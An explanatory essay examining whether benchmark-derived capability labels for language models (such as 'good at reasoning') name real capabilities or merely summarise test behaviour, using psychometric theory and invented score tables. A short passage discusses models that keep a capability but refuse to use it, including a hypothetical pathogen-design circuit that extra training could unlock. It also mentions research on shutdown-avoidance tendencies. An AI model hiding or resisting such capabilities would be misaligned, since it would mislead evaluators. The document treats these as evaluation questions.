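# Benchmark-derived capability labels: whether they name capabilities or summarise behaviour

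## What capability labels are and how benchmark scores produce them

A capability label is a word or grade that people give to an artificial intelligence (AI) model because of its test results, such as "good at reasoning", "strong coder" or "High in cyber". Most models with such labels are large language models, programs that have learned from huge quantities of text to predict the next fragment and that write answers by predicting one fragment after another. The tests are usually benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Each task or question in a benchmark is called an item.

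Kearns observes in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2025) that users and policymakers care whether a system can do mathematics, rather than how it did on one particular set of problems, because that ability determines whether it can file taxes, price insurance or teach children. Yet researchers mostly report the score as if it were the ability. Whether this is justified depends on what the label stands for. It might name something definite in the model that produces the right answers, or it might be shorthand for the right answers themselves. Psychologists faced the same choice over human abilities long before language models, and much of the vocabulary for discussing it comes from them.

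### From thirty marks to one word

In an invented example of how a label comes about, a researcher writes six puzzles, gives them to five models and marks each answer 1 for right or 0 for wrong.

| Model | Number sequence | Syllogism | Analogy | Word problem | Seating puzzle | Long plan | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 83% |
| B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 67% |
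| C | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 67% |
| D | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| E | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 17% |

*Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (Freiesleben, 2026) gives the example of the number sequence 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13. Only 21 counts as the right next number.

The core of a language model takes in a list of text fragments and returns a score for every fragment that might follow. To get even one answer to mark, the tester has to add a tokenizer that cuts the question into fragments, a procedure for choosing among the scored fragments, and a prompt that puts the question into words. The harness is the software around a model during a test, including its prompts, tools, memory and number of attempts. In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, Harding and Sharadin count all of this as conditions of the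 test and only the core as the model, though they admit that this boundary is largely conventional. The boundary matters for labels because, on their account, if model D fails the word problem with one prompt and solves it with another, its capability stayed the same and only the means of drawing it out changed.

The next step is to average the item scores. Jo and Wilson (2025), in *Position*, point out that averaging assumes a theory of capability in which every item is equally informative. Models B and C both score 67%, but B solved the four items on the left, while C missed the syllogism and the analogy and solved the two items that most other models missed. A scoring method that gives items different weights could give B and C different scores.

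The resulting ranking (A first, then B and C, then D, then E) depends on which six puzzles the researcher chose. If the researcher replaced the syllogism and the analogy with two more long plans, and each model did on them exactly as it did on the original plan, C would score 100% and A would drop to 50%, though no model had changed. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes real rankings, too, as fragile with respect to the choice of benchmarks.

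Then somebody writes that model A is "good at reasoning", which goes beyond the data. Every step up to the ranking only rearranges thirty marks, but "reasoning" also covers contract disputes, diagnoses and proofs, and nobody tested model A on those. The behaviourist B. F. Skinner thought that trouble starts as soon as one turns the adjective "able" into the noun "ability", a remark that Borsboom (2009), in *Latent variables*, put at the head of the chapter.

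The last step is a prediction that model A will cope well with a disputed insurance claim. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* gives two conditions for this sort of inference. The model must not have trained on the benchmark's items, and it must have learned the concepts the benchmark was meant to test. Nobody can check either condition from the table, because a model that was trained on the five answers would have the same row of marks as one that worked them out.

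Readers seldom take "good at reasoning" as shorthand for "83% on these puzzles". As Freiesleben notes, people understand "reasoning" as they would if it described a colleague. They generalise broadly and assume that related abilities come with it. A cautious writer could coherently intend only the shorthand, in which case the claim stays within the data until the writer uses it to make a prediction.

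### How far different labels reach

"Solves quadratic equations" is a task name, which covers the items in the test and others of the same sort. Even a label this narrow can be hard to apply. Burden (2024), in *Evaluating AI Evaluation*, imagines the chess computer Deep Blue beating a world champion but losing to an amateur, and asks whether it would then be "good at chess".

"Mathematical reasoning" is the name of an ability, and it depends on a theory about which tasks belong together. *From Isolated Tasks to Structured Capabilities* (2026) offers one such theory, with 14 domains and 91 subskills. The domains can overlap, and one of them, "language-pragmatic competence", covers hints, indirect requests, figures of speech, politeness and several other things. Freiesleben borrows the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory of human intelligence, which puts narrow tasks at the bottom, broad capabilities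 above them and one general factor at the top. In that scheme, reasoning is a weighted composite of tasks such as continuing sequences, judging syllogisms and planning, and its meaning depends partly on how it relates to neighbouring capabilities such as working memory.

General indices combine scores from many benchmarks into one number. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) builds such a scale but concedes that it is unclear what a "capabilities score" of 3 means. Risk grades, such as "High" in cybersecurity, also involve a threshold that somebody chose, and a decision about safeguards or release usually depends on whether a model reaches it.

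Labels can also be vague about how robust a capability is. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) distinguishes between a capability being absent, partially present and robustly present. "Can reason" might mean that the capability is partially or robustly present, and one silly mistake refutes at most the claim that it is robustly present.

A chart labelled "capability" may show only performance. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) notes that many radial plots with this label show average scores split up by benchmark. Burden uses mazes to illustrate the difference between performance and capability. A tester could report that a system solved 80% of the mazes in a set, or report the largest maze it solves reliably. Adding a hundred easy mazes would raise the percentage but not the largest size,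 so the size comes closer to describing the system itself, while the percentage also depends on the test set.

### Construct, latent variable and mechanism

Three technical terms are common in arguments about what explains a score. A construct is an attribute, such as reasoning, that testers want to measure but cannot observe directly. Construct validity is the degree to which test scores support claims about that attribute. A latent variable is an unobserved quantity in a statistical model that accounts for patterns in the observed scores. For the table above, a statistician could assign each AI model one hidden number and each puzzle a difficulty, and let the chance of a right answer rise as the model's number increases relative to the puzzle's difficulty. A mechanism is the set of parts and operations inside an AI model that produce a behaviour.

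Even if a test measures reasoning and the hidden number is the amount of reasoning, the model may not contain a component that does the reasoning. In *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables*, Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden hold that latent variable models make consistent sense only if the latent variable is real, and that it may well cause scores. But they deny that this causal relation applies to any individual person in the usual models, which describe differences between people. Applied to the table, this means A's higher hidden number could explain why A outscored D without anything inside A corresponding to that number. Weinberger objected that a latent variable must be a cause within the individual if it is a cause at all. In his reply, *What is causal about individual differences?*, Borsboom credits Weinberger with spelling out how strong the assumptions behind such models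 are.

Matching scores do not reveal a mechanism either. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) stresses that many different internal organisations can yield the same outputs or benchmark statistics. It calls it the "ascription fallacy" to explain a machine's outputs by the processes that explain human ones because the machine performs at a human level.

### Three ways to read a label

On the realist reading, a label names a definite property of the model that causes its scores. Freiesleben attributes the strictest version to Borsboom, who requires that the construct exist and that variation in it cause the variation in test results. *On the Measure of a Model* (2025) identifies a cruder version that is pervasive in AI research, the assumption that benchmark success reflects a single trait called intelligence. If realists are right about "reasoning", scores on different tests of reasoning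 should rise and fall together for a reason other than shared wording or training data. Researchers should also be able to find the cause inside the model, and damaging it should lower scores on reasoning tasks but not on other tasks. Freiesleben doubts that the realist standard can be met at present, because it is unclear what it would mean for a language model to possess reasoning beyond behaving in ways that resemble it.

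On the weaker, dispositional reading, a label is a claim about what the model would do under stated conditions, regardless of what inside it produces the behaviour. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* expresses this as *f*|<sub>*A*</sub> ≈ *g*, which means that over the set of inputs *A*, the model *f* behaves approximately like the function *g*. If *g* is addition and *A* is all pairs of two-digit numbers, the model can add two-digit numbers.

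Harding and Sharadin think that success alone is not enough to show a capability, because a model can succeed by coincidence. If a user tells a model to output 57 whatever the question and then asks for 23 + 34, the answer will be right but won't show whether the model can add. On their account, a model is able to do X if, under some background conditions, it reliably succeeds at X whenever its output is best explained as aiming at X. They call this aiming "trying", though they say their account does not depend on the word. In their behavioural test for trying, changing 23 to 24 should change the answer, but rewording the question as "the sum of 23 and 34" should not. The model told to output 57 fails this test because it gives the same answer when the numbers change.

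If the dispositional reading is right, a model should still succeed when a prompt is reworded without changing the task, and its failures should cluster in conditions that testers can identify. But one bad result never quite refutes the label, because an untried prompt might still produce success. The dispositional reading is also harder to separate from realism than the definitions suggest. Harding and Sharadin accept that behaviour underdetermines what an output is aimed at, and that finding out may require looking inside the model. Burden defines capabilities as latent factors that cause differences in test performance, and says that this broadly corresponds to Harding and Sharadin's account. Burden's definition seems closer to realism than their account, since their behavioural test requires no such cause.

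On the summary reading, a label only abbreviates observed results. *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs* (2026) comes close to this view when it says that its terms, including "shutdown avoidance", stand for "clusters of outputs under a scoring rule". However, it defines capability as what a system "can do" under a stated protocol, which suggests a disposition. A strict summary reader has no reason to expect results on one reasoning benchmark to carry over to another. *On the Measure of a Model* points out that under operationalism, the doctrine that ties a concept to the procedure for measuring it, purely empirical measures cannot demonstrate that two instruments measure the same property. The labels from two benchmarks would then be distinct even if they used the same word. If results do carry over, the summary reader can record the regularity and predict that it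 will continue, but cannot explain it.

Model C got the syllogism wrong, but suppose it gets the item right once the tester changes the names of the people in it. Someone with the summary reading records the two answers as a 0 and a 1. A realist wants to know whether the same process produced both, and someone with the dispositional reading wants to know which wordings reliably lead to a right answer.

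### Predicting, explaining and naming one thing

A label is predictive if knowing it improves forecasts about tasks outside the test. It is explanatory if it gives a reason why the model succeeded. It names one thing if the successes it covers have a common source. People who call a label "real" or "meaningful" often mean only one of these, and evidence for one can be very weak evidence for the others.

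Harding and Sharadin give the example of Kevin, who sorts Ming vases from forgeries. They suggest he might do well without the skill, for example by memorising which vases are which, or by separating worn vases from well-kept ones when the forgeries happen to be the worn ones. He could do some of each, in an auction house where he knows most of the vases and the forgeries among the rest are the worn ones. The label "good at spotting forgeries" would then predict his results very well, and his employer could rely on it. It would not explain those results, because his memory and eye for wear explain them. Nor would it name one thing, since he could lose his memory for vases and still judge wear as well as before.

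A realist about Kevin's label needs it to pass on all three counts. The dispositional reading needs only a narrower claim. Harding and Sharadin claim that Kevin lacks the general ability but may have one specific to that auction house. On the summary reading, the label is a record of past sales.

Some evaluators would agree with the auctioneer that a benchmark only has to predict what happens in use. Jo and Wilson grant that performance in use may be the final test, but they argue that an explicit account of the capability makes clear what the score is supposed to predict, and that without one a good score can hide the ways in which a system fails. Kevin's employer, for example, would discover such a failure when a consignment of well-kept forgeries that Kevin had never seen arrived.

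## When a label explains behaviour and when it restates it

Suppose a user asks a language model "What is 347 + 285?", it answers 632, and somebody says it got the sum right because it can add three-digit numbers. If the only evidence for that ability is that the model got this sum and others like it right, the explanation is circular, because it uses an ability inferred from the answers to explain those same answers. Broader labels can be circular in the same way, for example when "reasoning ability" is used to explain why a model solves problems and the only evidence for that ability is that the model solves them.

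Molière made fun of physicians who said that opium causes sleep by means of a "dormitive virtue", which just means a power to put people to sleep. The philosopher Robert Cummins, in *"How does it work?" vs. "What are the laws?"*, thinks that psychologists do much the same whenever they explain behaviour by citing a law. He suspects, for example, that the Law of Effect only restates in more general terms the fact that a pigeon pecks a key more often if it gets food for pecking. Keil and Wilson report in *Explanation and Cognition* that young children do this too. A five-year-old who is asked how something works will usually say "because" and then repeat what the thing does.

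The charge of circularity is easy to answer where it concerns evidence. If a tester infers from 500 sums that a model can add, and uses that ability to explain its correct answer to another sum, the evidence doesn't include the answer being explained. The charge is harder to answer where it concerns content, because even with separate evidence, "it can add" might mean only that the model tends to give correct answers to sums.

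### Aptitude

The label "aptitude" was useful in American university admissions for a long time without explaining much. The College Board, which runs admissions tests, introduced the Scholastic Aptitude Test in 1926. Many people took "aptitude" to mean a talent for study that didn't depend on what pupils had been taught at school. The Board offered separate Achievement Tests to measure what pupils had learned in subjects such as chemistry and French.

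Admissions officers could use SAT scores because they helped predict first-year grades. The officers did not need to know whether a high score came from wide reading, algebra practice, quick work or general talent, since any mixture of these could have produced the same correlation. The distinction between aptitude and achievement was also hard to defend, because nobody can answer a vocabulary question without having learned the words. In the early 1990s the College Board changed "Aptitude" in the test's name to "Assessment" and renamed the Achievement Tests as well. A few years later it said that the letters SAT no longer stood for anything. Admissions officers could still use past scores and grades to predict how new applicants would do.

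Cummins gives a clear case of prediction without explanation. Sailors predicted the tides from tables for centuries before Newton explained them, and his explanation did not improve the predictions. We can also explain things we can't predict. We understand quite well why a falling leaf swirls, but predicting its path would be hopeless. So good forecasts do not show that a capability label explains anything, and a correct account of a model's workings might not improve the forecasts.

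### Intervening variables and hypothetical constructs

The psychologists MacCorquodale and Meehl (1948) proposed a way to tell whether a theoretical term only summarises observations or also implies something beyond them. They called terms that only summarise "intervening variables", and their example from physics is electrical resistance. Saying that a wire has a resistance of 10 ohms means that 10 volts will drive a current of 1 ampere through it, 20 volts a current of 2 amperes, and so on. Measurements that fit this pattern are all that is needed for the statement to be true.

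The word "electron" is different because it is supposed to name a thing. MacCorquodale and Meehl called such words hypothetical constructs. Statements about electrons have what they, following the philosopher Hans Reichenbach, call "surplus meaning", so the statements could be false even if every measurement so far had come out as expected. For example, at a fixed temperature, the pressure of a gas times its volume is constant. Physicists can derive this law from the assumption that gases consist of small particles that bounce off the walls of the container, but they cannot derive the existence of the particles from the law.

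In psychology, MacCorquodale and Meehl's main example was "habit strength", which Clark Hull calculated from the number of rewards an animal had received, their size, the delay before each one, and the time between signal and response. They pointed out that the equation could be divided into named variables in fifteen equivalent ways, all predicting the same behaviour. If "habit strength" only names one part of the equation, asking whether it really exists is the same as asking whether the equation fits. But if Hull also means a state of the nervous system, he could be wrong even though the equation fits perfectly.

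An average benchmark score is an intervening variable in this sense. If someone says that a model has "67% reasoning" and means only that it solved four puzzles out of six, anyone who accepts the puzzle results must also accept the reasoning score. They can object only that the average is an inconvenient way to group the results.

People rarely keep to such a narrow meaning for long, though, and MacCorquodale and Meehl use Freud's "libido" to show how the meaning shifts. A writer first introduces the word as a general term for sexual needs. A few chapters later, the writer says that the libido flows, gets dammed up and turns into anxiety. MacCorquodale and Meehl accepted that libido was unobservable, as electrons had been, but objected that the writer had added the new properties without saying so, and that nothing known about nervous tissue could correspond to a fluid under pressure. The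 meaning of "reasoning" can shift in the same way. A developer might define it as the average score on a set of puzzles and then report that training on computer code had "transferred" reasoning to legal questions. The second claim requires something inside the model that can transfer from one task to another, which an average cannot do.

The two kinds of word have to fit different evidence. MacCorquodale and Meehl note that B. F. Skinner used only intervening variables, so no discovery about the brain could contradict his account. Anyone who uses a hypothetical construct has to make sure that it fits what is known about the underlying mechanisms. Someone who reads a capability label as a summary of behaviour can therefore ignore studies of model internals, but a realist, who thinks the label names a cause of the scores, has to take them into account.

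MacCorquodale and Meehl classed dispositions such as solubility with the intervening variables, which puts the dispositional reading closer to the summary reading than to realism. But they did not think such concepts were merely matters of definition. Physicists can measure an electric current by the silver it deposits, by how far it deflects a needle, or by the hydrogen it releases from water. No definition guarantees that the three methods will agree, so their agreement is a discovery about electricity. Similarly, a tester could check whether a model can add by giving it sums in digits, sums in words, or shopping bills. If people use "can add" for success on all three, they assume that the results will agree, and they could be wrong.

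### Capacities as the thing to explain

Cummins treats capacities, such as seeing depth or learning a language, as complicated dispositions and as the main things psychology has to explain. Citing a capacity as the explanation therefore leaves the capacity itself to be explained.

Cummins imagines two machines that multiply. One uses the method of partial products taught in school, and the other adds a number to itself repeatedly. The second machine takes about twice as long to work out 24 × *N* as 12 × *N*, while the time the first one takes depends roughly on how many digits the multiplier has. "It can multiply" is true of both machines but leaves out how they differ. Timing can help an investigator tell them apart, though Cummins adds that somebody could build a third machine to fake the timings of the second.

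His own proposal is functional analysis, which means breaking a capacity down into simpler ones that produce it when they operate in the right order. In the case of 347 + 285, one possible analysis is the school method:

- 7 and 5 make 12, so write 2 and carry 1.
- 4, 8 and the carried 1 make 13, so write 3 and carry 1.
- 3, 2 and the carried 1 make 6, which gives 632.

The analysis has consequences that the label alone lacks. If carrying failed and everything else still worked, the answer would be 522, but 321 + 456 would still correctly give 777. Cummins says that an analysis explains more if the simpler capacities are much less sophisticated than the original one and different in kind from it, and if they must be organised in a complicated way to produce it. By that measure "dormitive virtue" explains nothing, because it analyses the power to cause sleep into the same power.

 

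None of these steps refers to a part of the system doing the addition. Weiskopf (2011), in *Models and Mechanisms in Psychological Explanation*, argues that this need not be a defect, because a functional analysis can meet the usual standards for a good mechanistic explanation without identifying any components. Cummins is a little stricter. He thinks the analysis must end in simple capacities that we can trace to the system itself, since otherwise we have no reason to believe that this system does the task in this way. The school method, for example, might correctly explain a child's answer but not a language model's. Cummins also noticed that programmers can train a network to do a task they have no idea how to do themselves, and may end up with little idea of how the network does it.

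### What a bare disposition still rules out

One can accept all this and still hold that dispositions explain something. If a patient falls asleep after drinking opium in wine, "opium has a dormitive virtue" implies that the opium caused the sleep, rather than the wine or a long day. That would be helpful at an inquest, even though it wouldn't teach pharmacology students how opium causes sleep.

"It can add" also rules out luck. The sum of two three-digit numbers lies between 200 and 1,998, so a program that guessed at random in that range would be right about once in 1,799 tries. A model that gets 490 out of 500 sums right did not do so by luck. Harding and Sharadin imagine a program called UNIFORM that picks every text fragment at random. It could, by a fluke, produce any answer a language model has ever given, but they think very few claims about UNIFORM's abilities would be true.

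The label also covers untested cases. There are 810,000 ordered pairs of three-digit numbers, and a benchmark of 500 sums covers less than 0.1% of them, so the claim that a model can add is almost entirely about sums it has not been given. Barack and Jaegle (2022), in *Extended Intelligence*, make this point about people when they write that a student who is good at maths could solve some problems they have never seen. Such a claim could turn out to be false on new problems, whereas a pure restatement of past results could not.

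Barack and Jaegle also give a reason not to identify a disposition with a mechanism. People's brains differ, sometimes dramatically, without a matching difference in intelligence, so a word tied to one causal organisation would separate people we want to describe alike. But Barack and Jaegle think the disposition belongs to an agent together with its context. In their example, a battery, a wire and a socket are disposed to light a bulb only when combined. This complicates the claim that a label rules out outside help. If a language model sends its sums to a calculator, the pair can add, and whether the calculator counts as help depends on where we draw the system's boundary.

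### How "gene" was filled in

A label can also be a placeholder for a cause that nobody has found yet. The Philosophers' Magazine quotes the geneticist Thomas Hunt Morgan as saying in his 1934 Nobel lecture, *The Relation of Genetics to Physiology and Medicine*, that geneticists did not agree on whether genes were real or purely fictitious, and that it made no difference to their experiments. The historian Raphael Falk holds that the gene was then both a device for predicting offspring from parents and a supposed physical unit of heredity. In MacCorquodale and Meehl's terms, the first is an intervening variable and the second a hypothetical construct.

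The placeholder "gene" succeeded because it already implied something about what genes would turn out to be. Breeding experiments had sorted the flies' traits into four groups that tended to be inherited together, and, as the Nobel Prize biography *Thomas H. Morgan* recounts, the flies had four pairs of chromosomes. The match could have been a coincidence, but in 1916 Calvin Bridges used cases in which the sex chromosomes had failed to separate properly to prove that chromosomes carry the genes. Alfred Sturtevant, another member of the group, worked out from breeding results alone that stretches of chromosome could be the wrong way round, before anyone saw this under a microscope.

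Libido also had properties, but nobody could find anything in the nervous system that matched them. So promising that a mechanism will be found is not enough. A score of 67% on reasoning puzzles implies nothing about how many parts the model uses or how they are arranged. The column-by-column analysis of addition implies that part of the model should keep track of the carried 1, and that disabling this part should change the answer from 632 to 522. Researchers have looked for arithmetic circuits in language models, and they can test claims like this one.

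Even a successful placeholder may end up naming more than one thing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the gene a "concept in flux", Falk's phrase, and explains that such concepts can have related but different meanings in different lines of research.

### If the model tried, would it succeed?

Harding and Sharadin wrote their account for AI models. They aim to keep what is useful in the idea of a disposition without counting accidental success as a capability. On their account, a model can do X if, under some background conditions, it reliably succeeds at X when it tries. Trying, in this sense, does not require the model to want anything.

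They think most AI practitioners use a simpler definition, under which a model can do X if it reliably succeeds at X under some conditions. Their counterexample is BERT, a 2018 language model that did well on tests of whether one sentence follows from another. Much of its success came from crude rules, such as accepting any conclusion that shared enough words with the premise. Its performance fell when researchers wrote examples for which these rules gave the wrong answer.

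Harding and Sharadin judge whether an output was aimed at addition by varying the numbers and the wording, predicting that only new numbers will change the answer. On this view, the label explains an answer to the extent that it supports such predictions. Cummins would object that a tide table also predicts what would happen on a different day, but doesn't explain the tides. The disagreement is partly about the word "explain". Harding and Sharadin's test can distinguish adding from repeating a number in the prompt. But they concede that a purely behavioural test cannot separate capabilities that behave identically under all conditions, so it cannot distinguish carrying from counting upwards if both always give the same answers.

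In practice, they suggest that evaluators discard the outputs that were not attempts and see how often the rest succeed. These invented results for 500 sums show what that does:

| Condition | Attempts | Right answers | Score on all 500 | Success when trying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 420 | 400 | 80% | 95% |
| Solved examples come first | 495 | 470 | 94% | 95% |
| Model writes out its steps | 420 | 416 | 83% | 99% |

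Solved examples in the prompt raise the score here because the model attempts more sums. Harding and Sharadin think such examples work partly this way in real models, while asking for written steps makes an attempt more likely to succeed. They also think that training on human preferences, which developers use to make models refuse harmful requests, mostly makes a model less likely to try, so the capability remains but is harder to draw out.

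Extra training is a harder case because they identify a model by its architecture and parameters, so changing the parameters strictly produces a different model. But if very little extra training makes it succeed, they count this as indirect evidence that the original could already do the task. They suggest that the computing power needed might measure how hard the capability is to elicit. They also think a fair comparison may require different prompts for different models, since one prompt might suit one model and hamper another.

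They raise a difficulty for their own account. Suppose that training worked perfectly and no prompt could ever get the model to attempt a harmful task. The model would seem to have lost the ability, yet "if it tried, it would succeed" might still be true. Philosophers have long discussed similar human cases, such as a person who could dance but gets so nervous when she tries that she flails about. One repair is to require that some action practically available to the model would lead it to do the task. For a model that only writes text, an action is available to the extent that the model is likely to write something that counts as doing it.

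Careless mistakes are a problem for the behavioural test too. Suppose a model does add but sometimes slips, and answers 642 to one wording of the sum and 632 to another. The test requires the answer to stay the same when only the wording changes, so an evaluator who applied it strictly would exclude the 642 as a non-attempt. Slips are likely to be less stable than right answers, so these exclusions would inflate the model's success rate. If 15 of the 20 mistakes in the first row of the table were slips of this kind, success when trying would rise from 95% to 99%. Harding and Sharadin say that theirs is only one possible test, and that for some tasks, such as translation, any change to the input may be relevant.

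A model that uses a calculator also poses a problem for the test. Its answers change with the numbers and not with the wording, so it passes. Harding and Sharadin normally count surrounding software as a background condition, which would mean that the model can add. They could avoid this conclusion by counting the model and its calculator as a new model, as they recommend for especially complex software, but then whether the original model is credited with addition would depend on where they draw its boundary rather than on the test.

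### Performance over a domain or a computation inside

*Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* offers two conceptions of capability, which draw the line between explaining and restating behaviour differently. On the first, a capability is performance over a stated domain of inputs, expressed as *f*|<sub>*A*</sub> ≈ *g*. A tester checks a sample and then needs an argument that the model will perform similarly on the untested inputs. That argument can fail unexpectedly. GPT-4 was worse at a counting task when the right answer was an unusual number such as 83 than when it was 100. A person who can count to 100 can normally count to 83, so a tester who chose the domain with people in mind would have missed the gap.

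On the second conception, a capability is a computation inside the model. A circuit is a part of a network that carries out some computation. On this view, a model can add if it contains a circuit that can perform addition, even if that circuit is inactive when somebody asks for a sum.

Four invented models show where these conceptions and Harding and Sharadin's account come apart on three-digit addition:

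| Model | Performance over all three-digit sums | Harding and Sharadin | Computation inside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds column by column | Can add | Can add | Can add |
| Has stored all 810,000 answers | Can add | Can add | Depends on whether looking up counts as adding |
| Has stored only the 500 benchmark answers | Cannot add | Cannot add in general | Cannot add |
| Contains an adding circuit but refuses every sum | Cannot add | Can add, if some condition makes it try | Can add |

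Harding and Sharadin say that if Kevin, their vase expert, had memorised every Ming vase, it would be fair to say that he could detect forgeries. By the same reasoning, it may be fair to say that the model with 810,000 stored answers can add three-digit numbers, even if its method may look like cheating. If the label covers only three-digit sums, the stored answers support every prediction based on it. They give no reason to expect success with four-digit sums, whereas the column method does.

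The model that refuses every sum matters more for safety. A company that wants a bookkeeping assistant can reasonably say that this model cannot add, because the model will never give it a total. But if the model had a circuit for designing pathogens instead of one for adding, a regulator would want to know, since someone might remove the refusals with a little extra training. The internal conception suits the regulator's question but is harder to apply, because researchers have to find the circuit first, and failing to find one does not show that none exists.

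Neither conception settles whether a model has a capability when the prompt explains part of the task. A model that can add may manage to multiply if the prompt explains and demonstrates, in exhaustive detail, how to multiply by repeated addition. Harding and Sharadin's definition seems to imply that the model could multiply all along, because there are conditions under which it tries and succeeds. *Foundational Challenges* treats it as an open problem whether such a prompt reveals a capability or creates one. Few teachers who had just taught a pupil to multiply would say that the pupil could already do it, though the pupil was clearly able to learn.

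## What makes a test valid, and how often benchmark authors show it

A tester can defend a benchmark of three-digit sums by drawing the sums at random from the 810,000 possible pairs. A tester can't defend a reasoning benchmark this way because nobody can list all reasoning problems, and there is no undisputed measure of reasoning to compare the scores with. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) explains how to validate a test in this position. An employer can ignore the problem if he uses a block test only to predict how people will do at work, but anyone who says that the test measures an attribute has to address it.

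Suppose a researcher writes a benchmark of 500 puzzles, made up of number sequences, syllogisms and planning problems. A model solves 83% of them, and its developer says it is good at reasoning. But the model does very badly on tests of working memory, the ability to keep information in mind while using it. Freiesleben notes that some studies suggest real language models show this combination. Whether the poor working memory results count against the developer's claim depends on what makes a test valid, and psychologists have given three main answers.

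### Reasoning as a position in a network

Cronbach and Meehl hold that making clear what something is means stating the laws in which it occurs. They call the connected set of these laws a nomological network. The laws may be statistical, and they can connect a construct to another construct or to something observable, but at least some must involve observable things. A network for reasoning might include the laws that better reasoners solve more number sequences, tend to have better working memory, and have no more emotional intelligence than other people. A researcher then validates a test of reasoning by checking whether its scores fit these laws.

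Cronbach and Meehl illustrate this with an invented test that correlates at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed an exam. The test might measure proneness to anxiety, but it might also measure academic ambition. In further studies, it correlates at 0.45 with how tense a student's fraternity brothers say he is, and at 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale. It has almost no correlation with social class or career aims, which makes ambition an unlikely explanation. No single correlation is enough to show that the test measures anxiety, but all of them are consistent with it.

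They also show how to put rough limits on validity. Suppose that creativity is by definition independent of knowledge, and that a supposed creativity test correlates at 0.40 with a test of arithmetic knowledge. The square of a correlation is the share of variation that two measures have in common, so at least 16% of the reliable variation in the creativity scores is irrelevant to creativity. If the test also correlates at 0.60 with a laboratory problem that calls for some creativity, creativity would account for between 36% and 84% of that variation, though the lower limit is tentative.

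New results can change what a construct means. In another of their examples, a psychologist builds an intelligence test from seven subtests and finds that only four correlate with one another: vocabulary, arithmetic, general information and similarities. He concludes that intelligence is the manipulation of words. He then finds that the same four also correlate with a test in which people arrange blocks after receiving instructions in mime, so he has to revise his definition.

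A network can also connect tests that look nothing alike. Physicists measure the temperature of the sun and of a gas in a laboratory in different ways, but they call both temperature because their theory connects the two measurements to one quantity. Syllogisms and planning problems could likewise both measure reasoning if a theory connected them in the same way.

The model with good puzzle scores and poor working memory contradicts one of the laws in the network. Cronbach and Meehl allow three explanations: the puzzles don't measure reasoning, the network is wrong about reasoning and working memory, or the experiment was a bad test of the connection. A researcher who changes the network has in effect redefined reasoning, and must collect new data to test the new definition.

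This account is closest to the dispositional reading of labels. Cronbach and Meehl say that statements about constructs have this general form: people with the attribute will, in situation X, act in manner Y with some stated probability. But they also allow other readings, because some of their constructs are little more than descriptions extended to untested cases, while others involve hidden entities and processes.

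### Validating what people conclude from a score

Cronbach and Meehl also wrote that one validates "only a principle for making inferences", not the test itself. Samuel Messick and Michael Kane later built their accounts of validity on this idea. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, apply Kane's version to machine learning. An evaluator states the conclusion somebody wants to draw from a score, lists the conditions under which it would follow, collects evidence for and against each condition, and narrows the conclusion to what the evidence supports. The measurement *M* and the assumptions *A* together imply the inference *I*, written *M* ∧ *A* → *I*.

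They break large conclusions into smaller steps, since many conclusions share the same steps. For the 83% puzzle score, four of these steps might look like this:

| Step | Conclusion | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Generalisation | The model would solve about 83% of new puzzles of the same sort | The model is independent of the test puzzles, which are a random sample and numerous enough |
| Extrapolation | It would do about as well on other reasoning benchmarks | Scores hold up across related tasks and data, and one scoring rule is informative about others |
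| Conceptualisation | It would do about as well at reasoning generally | The puzzles capture the essentials of reasoning and cover its range, and the scoring rule reflects success at it |
| Decision | An insurer should let it review disputed claims | The decision rule reflects costs and benefits, is fair to different groups and has no harmful wider effects |

Kane compares the steps of the argument to the spans of a bridge, which fails if any one span fails. Freiesleben and Zezulka use ImageNet, a benchmark on which programs sort photographs into 1,000 classes, to show how an evaluator might repair a failed argument. When other researchers built a new test set by the original method, the programs did about 11% to 14% worse on the new photographs but kept their ranking. So an ImageNet score is a poor guide to how many photographs a program will classify correctly elsewhere, but a much better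 guide to which of two programs will do better.

The poor working-memory result doesn't affect how the model would do on another 500 puzzles. It matters if the developer wants readers to think the model reasons as people do. It may also matter a great deal to the insurer, because someone reviewing a claim has to keep the policy, the medical report and both sides' letters in mind.

The account does not require a cause behind the scores, so it suits the dispositional reading. It also suits a summary reader who only records scores and forecasts more of the same. A realist can use it too, if the list of conditions includes evidence of a cause. But the account does little to explain what reasoning is. Kane accepted that conclusions about theoretical constructs usually need a network, so Freiesleben and Zezulka add two conditions for capability claims: a theory that explains the construct and relates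 it to others, and test data that represent whatever the theory connects to the construct.

### Requiring that reasoning exist and cause the scores

Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden thought validity theory had become too complicated, and in *The Concept of Validity* (2004) they set only two conditions for a valid test. For a set of puzzles to be a valid test of reasoning, reasoning must exist, and differences in reasoning must cause the differences in models' scores.

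They weren't satisfied with correlations because a test can correlate with something it doesn't measure. A bathroom scale doesn't measure height, but because tall people tend to weigh more, its readings correlate with height, shoe size and arm length, just as a measure of height should. If a tall man loses ten kilograms, his reading falls but his height stays the same. Similarly, if bigger language models both solve more puzzles and remember more facts, a quiz on capital cities could correlate with every test of reasoning without measuring reasoning.

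Borsboom and colleagues therefore tell researchers to study the processes by which an attribute affects the scores, instead of its relations with other attributes. In their view, the poor working-memory result alone would not show that the puzzles were invalid. To judge validity, researchers would need to study what happens between reading a puzzle and answering it.

This standard applies the realist reading to tests, and successful prediction alone can't meet it. Freiesleben and Zezulka doubt that it competes with Kane's account, because it defines validity, whereas Kane's describes how to argue for it. An evaluator could accept both and treat the existence of reasoning as one more condition that needs evidence.

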